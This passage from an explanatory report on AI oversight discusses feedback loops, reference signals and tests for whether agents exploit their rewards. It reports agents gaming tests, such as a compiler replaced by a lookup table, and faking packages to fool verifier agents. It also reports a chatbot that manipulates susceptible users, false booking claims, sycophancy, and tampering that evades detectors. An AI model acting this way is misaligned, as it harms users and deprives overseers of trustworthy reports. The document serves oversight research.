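Here β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be positive. The greater the curvature, the less a shift in the data moves the best model. The ratio εβ/γ is an upper limit on loop strength, because each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most this ratio. In the video example β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. A loop that fails the condition may still settle, since ε describes the most sensitive case.

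Until recently, researchers had studied this convergence much more than how to measure the feedback from data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2025 conference paper by Li and colleagues that gave confidence intervals for repeatedly retrained models. The intervals require an estimate of g, the change in the next model when the current one changes by one unit. To estimate g, developers deploy the current model alongside slightly altered versions, one for each parameter, and compare the data each version produces. The alterations must be large enough for the differences to stand out from noise, but small enough to show the slope at the current model.

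The feedback also passes on statistical errors. An error in today's model changes tomorrow's data and so reaches the next model. With a single parameter, if V is the variance of the current model's error and Σ is the variance that each new sample adds, then

next V = g² × V + Σ

and V settles at Σ / (1 − g²). For g = 0.57, this is 48% more than Σ. An analyst who ignored the inherited error would draw intervals about 18% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only 89% of the time. In a simulation with this loop strength, Gao and colleagues found 88.8%.

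They tested the method in four settings. For each, the table gives the average loop strength near the stable point and how often an ordinary 95% interval, calculated after one round of training, contained that point.

| Setting | Loop strength | Intervals containing the stable point |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated lending, weak feedback | 0.008 | 82% |
| Simulated lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4% |
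| Support for school students | 0.13 | 80% |
| Choosing a language model's answering mode | 0.07 | 85% |

In the last setting, a router chooses a small language model's fast or slow mode for each of five attempts at a question. The mode that produces the best attempt becomes the router's next training label. Giving one mode more attempts makes it more likely to produce the best one, but the measured effect was weak.

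The test on students also used a simulator, fitted to real data, so none of these figures comes from a loop in a deployed system. Gao and colleagues estimated how the data respond to the model only in the lending simulations, using a statistical model of the right form. In the other two, they could calculate this response from known rules. The theory also assumes a loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks do not have. Nobody could test one altered version of a language model for each of its billions of parameters, but an overseer could vary a few settings, such as how often the support agent asks for five stars, and measure how the loop responds.

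### Agents that read their own notes

In the loops so far, the agent acts on something outside itself, but an agent that reads its own notes can form a loop without any outside response. Chen and colleagues measured how errors spread through such a loop. In their main experiment, a memory starts with ten notes about one fact, some of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieves eight notes at random, answers a plain question about the fact, and adds its answer to the memory, which keeps every note.

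They call the model's contribution to this loop the *copy function*, c(φ), which is the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved notes are false. If f is the false share of the whole memory, N the number of notes in it and c̄(f) the copy function averaged over random retrievals, then

expected change in f = (c̄(f) − f) / (N + 1)

The false share tends to rise when the agent writes falsehoods more often than they already occur in its memory. If false notes are a small share f of memory, a retrieval of eight notes includes one with a probability of about 8f, and the agent copies it with probability c(1/8). The chance of a new false note is then about 8f × c(1/8), which exceeds f if c(1/8) is greater than 1/8. The error will therefore spread unless the agent disregards a single false note among eight at least seven times in eight. For k retrieved notes,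 the threshold is 1/k, and k × c(1/k) serves as the branching ratio.

Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, using another real capital as the false answer. When one note in ten was false at the start, the threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. This is strong evidence if many runs went each way, but weaker if nearly all went the same way, because a constant guess would then also do well. When every retrieved note was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best.

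The expected direction of drift poorly predicts how a run will end when most notes are false at the start. When the fact was invented and nine in ten starting notes were false, the false share was expected to fall for four of the five models, but between 68% and 82% of these models' runs ended with a mostly false memory. In two runs of the same model, seven of the first eight retrieved notes were false. The model gave the true answer in one run, and the memory ended up 7% false, while in the other it repeated the falsehood, and the memory ended up 99% false.

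Most runs ended near one of these extremes. Only 3.6% of 220 runs finished with a false share between about 0.31 and 0.51, a range that would hold 20.6% of them if outcomes were evenly spread. The average false share described only 8.2% of the runs, by a criterion the researchers had fixed in advance. An overseer should therefore report how many runs ended mostly false rather than the average false share. Chen and colleagues don't know why runs commit to one extreme so early, and their data refuted their first explanation.

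Because the memory keeps growing, each new note changes its composition less than the one before. When fifteen true notes were added at the beginning, 20% of runs ended with a mostly false memory, compared with 33% when the same notes were spread evenly, 40% when they were added at the end, and 47% without them. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a larger test.

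The results also depend on how the agent retrieves its notes. Many real systems rank notes by their similarity to the question instead of drawing them at random. When 10% of the notes were false at the start, switching from random draws to ranking cut the share of runs that ended with mostly false notes from 53% to 3%. When 90% were false at the start, ranking raised that share from about 90% to 100%. Ranking tends to return the same notes every time, which pushes the memory towards whichever extreme it started nearer. An overseer who changes the retrieval method should repeat the whole test, even if the language model stays the same. The results don't apply directly to memories that delete or overwrite notes.

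### Whose loop it is, and whether the target moved

A branching ratio of 0.7 for a whole market does not show which traders are responsible. If the log records who caused each event, analysts can fit a version of the Hawkes process with a separate kernel for each pair of actors. Suppose two agents watch the same alarms, and each alarm that one agent causes leads that agent to cause 0.1 more on average and the other agent to cause 0.8 more. Together, the agents have a branching ratio of 0.9, so each outside alarm leads to an average of nine more. An overseer who looked only at how the first agent responds to its own alarms would measure a loop strength of just 0.1.

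Even this more detailed model can identify the wrong agent as the cause. If both agents react to an outside event that the log leaves out, and one reacts faster, its alarms will appear to trigger the other's. Randomly changing one agent's actions, as in the earlier noise experiments, gives better evidence of what that agent causes.

Loop strength also doesn't show whether the target changed along with the signal. When an investor buys shares because of good news, others may notice the price rising, infer that there is news, and buy too. The model counts the later price changes as self-generated, although they may bring the price closer to what the shares are worth. In the video example, people did watch the promoted video, so the view count accurately measures viewing, but it is more than three times too high as an estimate of how many people would have chosen the video without promotion.

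A signal can also be corrupted when the loop strength is zero, as when the support agent presses at random and ignores its ratings.

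## Comparing the signal with one the agent cannot reach

Nudges, instruments and estimates of loop strength show how the rating responds to the agent, but not whether it still measures satisfaction. To check that, the overseer needs a *reference signal*, a second measurement of the target that the agent's actions cannot influence. The support agent's overseer could hire an outside firm to survey customers, or check whether promised refunds arrived. Such measurements are usually slow or expensive, which is often why the agent steers by a different signal.

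### A gap that widens

Let R be the survey result, on the same scale as the rating, and let e be the survey's error, which is unrelated to the agent. Then

S = V + bA

R = V + e

S − R = bA − e

Satisfaction cancels out in the last line. A bad month lowers the rating and the survey equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. If the agent presses one unit harder, the gap widens by b, or half a point. If the pressing also annoys customers, both measurements fall, and the gap still shows how much the rating overstates satisfaction.

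The size of the gap on any one day means little, because people may answer surveys more harshly than rating forms. The overseer should measure the gap during a period when the agent had no reason to press people for better ratings, and then watch for changes. Changing the survey questions or the mix of respondents can also change the gap, so both should stay the same.

Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between one customer's rating and survey answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of d in the gap at the 5% level, the overseer needs about

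n = 15.7 × s² / d²

surveys before the change and as many after it. If s is 1, that is 63 surveys for a change of half a point and 1,570 for a tenth of a point. It helps to survey customers who also left a rating. Suppose satisfaction varies between customers with a variance of 1, and each measurement adds an error with a variance of 0.5. The difference between one customer's two answers then has a variance of 1, but the difference between two separate customers' answers has a variance of 3, so the overseer would need three times as many surveys. A smaller survey of all customers is still necessary, because an agent that chooses whom to ask for a rating can keep unhappy customers out of the paired sample.

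A gap that widens slowly takes longer to find. If it grows by g points a week and the overseer surveys n customers a week, a test for a trend has an 80% chance of success after T weeks, where

T³ ≈ 94 × s² / (n × g²)

With s = 1, g = 0.02 and 50 surveys a week, T is about 17 weeks, and the gap grows by a third of a point in that time. Halving the delay would take eight times as many surveys. A small, steady sample is therefore efficient, but the overseer should add surveys after each update, when a sudden change is most likely. The overseer should pick the conversations at random after they have ended, so the agent can't treat surveyed customers differently.

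### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

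Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

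The A/B test may have worked exactly as designed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on at least the ratings. The same kind of test on two versions of the support agent would show how an update changed its ratings. Like a drift detector, though, it could not show whether they rose because customers were happier or because the agent pressed customers harder for good ratings. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, but none measured sycophancy. Only the expert testers judged something close to the target, and their doubts were vague.

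OpenAI's account is an early assessment without figures, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from the effects of the other changes. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If so, asking the same users again some weeks later might have provided a useful reference. OpenAI now says it will block a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

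### Visible and hidden tests

References are cheaper for coding agents, because the overseer can write extra tests and hide them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test required both in a single query. The written specification already demanded such combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets. The researchers measured

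gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in lines of code, though size only roughly predicted the gap. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

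One task was to write a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it submitted looked up answers in this table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

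Letting an agent work longer does not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program run on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks where the visible score improved was 26 percentage points higher than the share where the hidden score improved. After 100 steps, it was 58 points higher. Some of this difference may be noise. If a program takes up 1% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5%, which is hard to measure.

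Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, but found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. The visible score is corrupted either way, because the agent's work raised the score more than it improved the program. A gap can also come from something the visible tests don't cover. Under human supervision, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed a standard suite of over 900 programs, all of them valid. On the SpecBench tests, the compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject.

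A small gap may be due to chance. An average SpecBench task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. If a program has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, the gap has a standard error of 5 points, so a single gap of less than about 10 points is weak evidence. Selection also creates gaps. If an agent writes ten equally good programs and submits the one with the best visible score, that score will be more than 5 points too high on average, even without cheating. To tell these causes apart, an overseer can add a third set of tests, hidden but otherwise like the visible ones. A drop from the visible tests to this set indicates lucky selection or memorised answers, and a further drop on the combined tests indicates features that do not work together.

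*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests of this kind. It gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The remaining tests were in a file that the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, three commercial agents produced nine solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. On review, four of these were honest attempts, three were shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and two were reward hacking. Each honest attempt failed only one hidden test, so the number of failures may help to distinguish mistakes from cheating. Three other shortcuts passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, because the tests did not cover enough kinds of input.

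Language models that read the code did better. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the cheating the researchers knew of. But apart from spot checks, people reviewed only solutions that an automatic method had flagged, so they could easily have overlooked cheating that no method flagged. In the later benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026), the best detectors ranked a hacked example above an honest one about 96% of the time, but the stronger detectors did worst on agents that had exploited their environment.

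### Several sensors instead of one reference

Sometimes people can't judge the outcome in the cases that matter most, because they don't understand what the agent did. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied whether several imperfect measurements could help. *Measurement tampering* means manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result.

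One of their four datasets consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault holding a diamond. Three measurements check whether the vault holds something shiny, whether it holds something hard, and whether a printed list of its contents includes the word "Diamond". If the robber takes the diamond, other code may leave a hard rock in its place and rewrite the other two checks. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone, which the researchers call a *fake positive*.

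The data come in two parts. The *trusted* programs are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted* programs are more varied and include fake positives, which the training data do not label as fake. The task is to distinguish these fake positives from real ones.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the program. To do this well, the model may have to determine whether the diamond is still there. They then looked for that information in the model's internal activations with a simple classifier called a *probe*, and compared several ways of training it. One probe learned to distinguish trusted programs from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and the researchers hoped that successful attempts would produce similar activations. Another probe learned to distinguish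 trusted programs whose measurements were all positive from untrusted ones whose measurements were all positive, in case the fakes had more unusual activations than the rest. A third method first removed the information that best separated positive from negative measurements, so that the probe would have to rely on something else. *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrained the whole model to predict whether all the measurements were positive, but left the untrusted positives out of that part of the training.

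The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the diamond data, the disagreement probe scored 0.93, the strangeness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The disagreement probe was also the best method on stories about an AI system that might deceive its auditors, and it beat simple training on an artificial text-editing task. On both, it scored well below a probe trained on the true answers. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct given its description and test cases, ordinary training did better than any of the new methods. Roger and colleagues also used fixed examples, so no agent had learned to evade the probes.

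Progress since then has been uneven. EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A simple detector of unusual activations scored 0.95 on average. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose suspected that detectors were partly responding to the names, so they used 16 names for each role. Scores fell on many tasks. The best average was 0.94 for one model and 0.79 for another, and no detector worked on every model and task. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reported competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. For now, these methods are better for choosing which cases people should inspect than for replacing inspection.

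### Scoring an action the agent did not take

An overseer can also change how the agent gets its feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer. Carrying out an action therefore can't raise that action's own score.

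Suppose an honest supervisor would give an agent 1 point for helping and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 5 points to the next score. In ordinary training, helping scores 1 and tampering scores 5, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent chooses an action to take and independently chooses an action to ask the supervisor about. If each choice is equally likely to be helping or tampering, the agent tampers half the time, which adds an average of 2.5 points to the score whichever action it asks about. Asking about helping then scores 3.5 on average, and asking about tampering scores 2.5. This 1-point difference is the same as in the honest scores, so the agent learns to help.

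More generally, let δ(k) be the supervisor's honest approval of action k, the one the agent asks about, and let c be the amount that the executed action adds to the score. Training changes the policy in proportion to the score times ∇ log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. The average change is

E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The last term can be split into two factors only if c does not depend on k. In that case, the last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to one, so the corruption has no effect on average.

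In a simulated test of this, an agent collects apples in a room. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

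Most of the improvement came from using approval feedback, which rates one action at a time and so gives the agent no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, so its judgement was much better than most people's would be.

For the support agent, reviewers could score replies that it drafted but did not send, such as the spare replies that Athey and colleagues propose to save. They would have to judge each reply without seeing how the customer reacted. The method would fail if the agent could persuade reviewers that pleading for five stars is good service, because that would specifically raise the scores of replies that plead. Uesato and colleagues concede that their independence assumption is too strong for many real settings,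 but learning is impossible if there is no limit on how feedback can be corrupted.

### Is the reference really out of reach?

The survey has a similar weakness. The agent can't edit the answers, but a customer it has just flattered may also be kinder to the survey firm. If each unit of pressing adds c points to the survey, then

S − R = (b − c)A − e

If c equals b, the gap never widens, however hard the agent presses. If b is 0.5 and c is 0.4, the gap is only a fifth of the corruption, so the overseer needs 25 times as many surveys to detect it as when c is 0.

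The two signals can agree more closely when the agent's pressing corrupts both. Suppose the amount of pressing varies at random with a variance of 1, and the survey's error has a variance of 0.25. If each unit of pressing adds half a point to the rating alone, the correlation between rating and survey is 0.80. If it adds half a point to both, the correlation rises to 0.91, because both now reflect the pressing as well as the satisfaction.

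The random nudges described earlier can test whether the survey is out of the agent's reach. If it is, and pressing makes nobody happier, survey answers should be unrelated to the nudges. With c = 0.5 and k = 1, they would instead rise by a third of a point for each unit of nudge. Such a rise could also mean that pressing makes customers happier. To decide between the two explanations, the overseer needs a measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether the refund arrived.

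An agent may also have direct access to the systems that check it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Even without such access, an agent can mislead a checker through the work it leaves behind. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. The tests could pass only if an agent faked the package or altered the tests. One of the systems, SetupX, uses separate verifier, "prosecutor" and "judge" agents to check the result. When no rule prohibited faking the package, its setup agent did so in all 16 runs of one experiment, and SetupX mostly recorded such runs as successes. The checkers inspected an environment that the setup agent had built, including the fake package.

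Matter's reference was reliable because it was fixed before the agents started. No correct setup existed, so any pass was false. An overseer can mix similar cases into ordinary work. For example, a test customer could ask the support agent for a booking that cannot succeed. Any message confirming the booking would be false, whatever rating followed.

A reference also stops being an independent check when developers train the agent on it. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. When they used the detector to penalise a new agent during training, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without the detector, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

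Choosing between versions produces a weaker form of the same effect. If developers try twenty prompts and keep the one with the best survey results, they favour prompts that happen to please the survey's respondents. They should keep a separate set of surveys or tests for the final check, and replace it once it has influenced a decision about the agent.

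## Testing whether the agent exploits the loop

A rating is corrupted if it diverges from an outside survey, and a test score is corrupted if hidden tests don't support it, but the gap doesn't show whether the agent has learned to produce it. For example, a support agent might plead for five stars because it copied the plea from an old script, or because pleading has raised its ratings before, and the gap can be the same in both cases.

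The most direct test is to subtract, for some weeks, the effect of pressing from the ratings the agent sees, so that it gains nothing by pressing. An agent that exploits the loop should gradually press less, and start again when the subtraction ends. This works only if the agent is still learning and the overseer has a good estimate of b. The overseer can also examine the design beforehand to see whether the agent has anything to gain from pressing.

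### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the agent's situation as a *causal influence diagram*, in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. One variable is the agent's decision, and another is its *utility*, the quantity it is meant to maximise. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe. For the support agent, the decision is its reply and the utility is the rating:

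reply → pressure on the customer → rating

reply → satisfaction → rating

mood before the conversation → satisfaction

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its decision can change its utility by way of X. Formally, under every optimal policy there is some decision d for which

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the utility, and U(X_d) is what the utility would be if X took the value d would give it and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the highest-rated reply solves the customer's problem and applies two units of pressure, the most the agent can apply. If the pressure were zero and satisfaction stayed the same, the expected rating would be one point lower, so the agent has an incentive to control the pressure. It also has an incentive to control satisfaction, which is what the overseer wants.

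Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows are enough to find such incentives. A diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The customer's earlier mood is not on such a path because the agent's reply cannot change it, even though the agent would gain if customers arrived in a better mood.

The diagram also suggests repairs. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender gets clicks by showing posts that change users' opinions. The researchers propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so that changing their opinions doesn't increase the reward. The predictions must be based on users' preferences from before the recommender influenced them, or the incentive returns.

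Control incentives do not include side effects. If pleading drives customers to a competitor and their departure never affects a rating, the agent causes the departures but has no incentive to cause them. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an effect is, so it looks the same whether a unit of pressing adds half a point or a thousandth of a point. It is only as accurate as the overseer's knowledge of what affects what. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a real learner may never discover an incentive that the diagram allows.

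### Unit tests for a training method

Krueger and colleagues built tests, which they describe as the first published, of whether a learning method reveals such an incentive. The tasks in these tests are simple enough that a learner should find the incentive if its training method lets it. Each task has an intended way to score well and a way to score better later by changing the environment. A learner passes if it ignores the second way.

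In one task, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero if the learner ignores its own influence on them. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second has no variance in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. The first number has a variance of 1, so predicting just over 0.5 raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25. If the second number normally has variance σ², this adds about 0.25 to the expected error in this round and removes σ² in the next, which lowers the total whenever σ² is above about 0.25.

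The other task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round and lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should defect. Cooperating is a failure in this test because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

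Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests but often failed under *population-based training*, which trains many copies side by side. At set intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. A copy that keeps cooperating earns 0 in the round that decides its survival, while one that keeps defecting earns −0.5. Selection can therefore favour cooperation even though no copy looks ahead.

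Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action from experience, failed in 10 of 30 runs without any selection between copies. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tried a random action only 10% of the time and otherwise chose the action it rated higher, so it usually cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. The failures required an invented memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and a first round that treated the previous move as cooperation. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect, so the result shows only that Q-learning can fail.

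The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This reduced failures under population-based training to near the ordinary level, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time.

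Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw, so every recommender changed its audience to some extent. Recommenders under population-based training became accurate faster than ordinary ones but also changed their audience faster. After a few hundred steps, that audience typically consisted of a single type of user. They changed their audience more than equally accurate ordinary recommenders did, but only above 60% accuracy. Swapping made no significant difference, perhaps because the copies of the environment had diverged and each needed different recommendations.

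The simulation is crude, and the pattern depended on users leaving or returning faster than their interests changed. The unit tests better support a narrower claim, that changing the training method can reveal an incentive while the task and reward stay the same. A company that runs twenty versions of its support agent and regularly replaces the worst-rated with copies of the best is doing something close to population-based training. Rotating the versions among client companies would stop a version from benefiting later from customers it had already influenced. It would not remove the incentive to plead for five stars, because pleading raises the rating in the same conversation.

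### Language models that respond to feedback

A language model can also start to exploit a signal without any further training. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied models whose outputs affect the world and so affect what the models read next. They define *in-context reward hacking* as optimising an objective during use while creating harmful side effects, which a model may do by repeatedly refining an output, such as a tweet, or by changing its course of action. In their experiments, the side effects increased as the models did better on the objective, and Pan and colleagues report that neither prompting nor larger models solved the problem.

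*LCO* (2026) repeated the tweet task, in which a model rewrites tweets to get more engagement. Toxicity increased in 50% to 80% of runs with unprotected models. If an increase means only that the last tweet was more toxic than the first, chance alone would give about 50%, so the lower end of the range is weak evidence. For comparison, the overseer could give some copies of the model the real engagement figures and others the same figures in shuffled order. If toxicity rises in 80% of runs with real figures and 50% with shuffled ones, about 39 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

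Training on feedback can produce more selective exploitation. Williams and colleagues also trained a model as a therapy chatbot. The simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and susceptible users gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the model also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

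A causal influence diagram could have predicted this. Susceptibility affects both the description the model reads and the feedback it earns, so the policy that earns the best feedback depends on susceptibility. Everitt and colleagues call this a *response incentive*. The experiment shows that the behavior can arise even when few users reward such encouragement, but no real users took part, so it does not show how many people would.

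Williams and colleagues also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the agent from falsely claiming to have made the booking, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. An agent that had merely picked up a bad phrase would probably not have replaced it with another tactic.

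### Planting an exploit and watching for it

It is often hard to tell from an agent's conduct whether it has cheated. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this difficulty by planting opportunities to cheat and using software to record whether the agent takes them. The agent plays text-based games such as Wordle with access to a simulated file system. Depending on the game, the file system contains the solution, program code with an exploitable bug, or files that let the agent read its opponent's instructions or add to them.

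Across 12 models and 21 games, the models hacked in an average of 17% of three-game runs. In further experiments with five models, they hacked more as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate but did not eliminate hacking. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost had little effect, and two of the models hacked less under pressure.

Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of earlier games. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again, which Roth and colleagues describe as addictive. They see this repetition, and written reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them, as evidence of intent. But a model that has found the solution file can use its memory of the file's location in later games, so repetition alone does not show that its motives have changed.

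The software counts merely opening the solution file as a hack, but the instructions did not forbid looking at other files, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent may open one out of curiosity. The overseer could distinguish curiosity from exploitation by planting a wrong answer in the solution file, since an agent that submits that answer has almost certainly used the file.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for warning signs that appear before a model starts hacking. They trained a coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. At intervals, they showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a solution might pass without solving the problem. The model could judge correctness from around training step 27, predict the tests'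 results from around step 47, and explain an exploit from around step 103. It began to hack in at least a quarter of its attempts around step 164.

The researchers then calculated the share of hacked solutions for which the model could do all three. Among versions that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those with a low share hacked 5% of the time twenty steps later, while those with a high share hacked 37% of the time. A high share is therefore a useful warning, although part of the difference may be because those versions were further along in training.

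They also changed whether hacking earned reward. At step 180, when the model hacked in about 40% of its attempts, they began to reward it on the complete tests. The hack rate fell to 6% within twenty steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before. When they restored the flawed tests, the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas it had originally taken 164 steps to reach that level. When they instead fixed two of the three weaknesses, between 85% and 91% of the hacks used the remaining one.

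This is strong evidence that the model's hacking followed the reward, though only in one kind of coding task with known weaknesses. A good code reviewer can also explain an exploit, so that ability alone is not misconduct. But an agent that stops cheating after an overseer corrects a signal may still be able to resume quickly when a similar weakness appears.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the support agent pleads with the 2% of customers who are easiest to influence, and pleading adds half a point to each of their ratings. The overall average rises by only 0.01 points. If the standard deviation is 1, the overseer would need 157,000 surveys before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, according to the formula given earlier for the gap between ratings and surveys. Within the susceptible group, 63 before and 63 after would be enough. If the overseer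 has to find these people by surveying customers at random, they would need to survey about 3,150 customers in each period.

This assumes that the overseer knows which group to examine. Testing twenty possible groups, with a significance threshold tightened to match, roughly doubles the number of surveys needed. Reading transcripts at random is unreliable, because a sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of containing no susceptible customers.

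Standard tests can miss the problem for the same reason. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models for sycophancy and toxicity with existing tests. The therapy model scored no worse than before training when 2% of its training users were susceptible. Adding general safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data.

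Averages over tasks have a similar weakness. Roth and colleagues' results for four of their models show how much the rate depends on the kind of opportunity:

| Model | Solution file | Program bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Adding to opponent's instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| o3 | 29% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% | 20% |
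| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% | 26% |

The averages for o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are similar, but o3 hacked only when playing alone, while Gemini hacked mostly when it had an opponent. The individual figures are rough because each model had only 25 runs with a program bug, so a rate of 28% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

For the support agent, the overseer should break down both the amount of pressing and the gap between ratings and surveys by:

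- signs that the customer depends on the agent or trusts it unusually easily
- whether the customer can check what the agent says, as the users in the booking task could not
- how difficult the request is
- whether the agent has previously gained from pressing and remembers it

The overseer can also test for targeting directly by giving the agent two copies of a conversation that differ only in the customer's description. Williams and colleagues compared their model's responses this way. If the agent encourages a harmful plan only when the description suggests a gullible customer, the customer's request cannot explain the difference. The descriptions should come from the same population as the training data, because an agent may respond to cues that a general test never includes.

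### When the agent recognises a test

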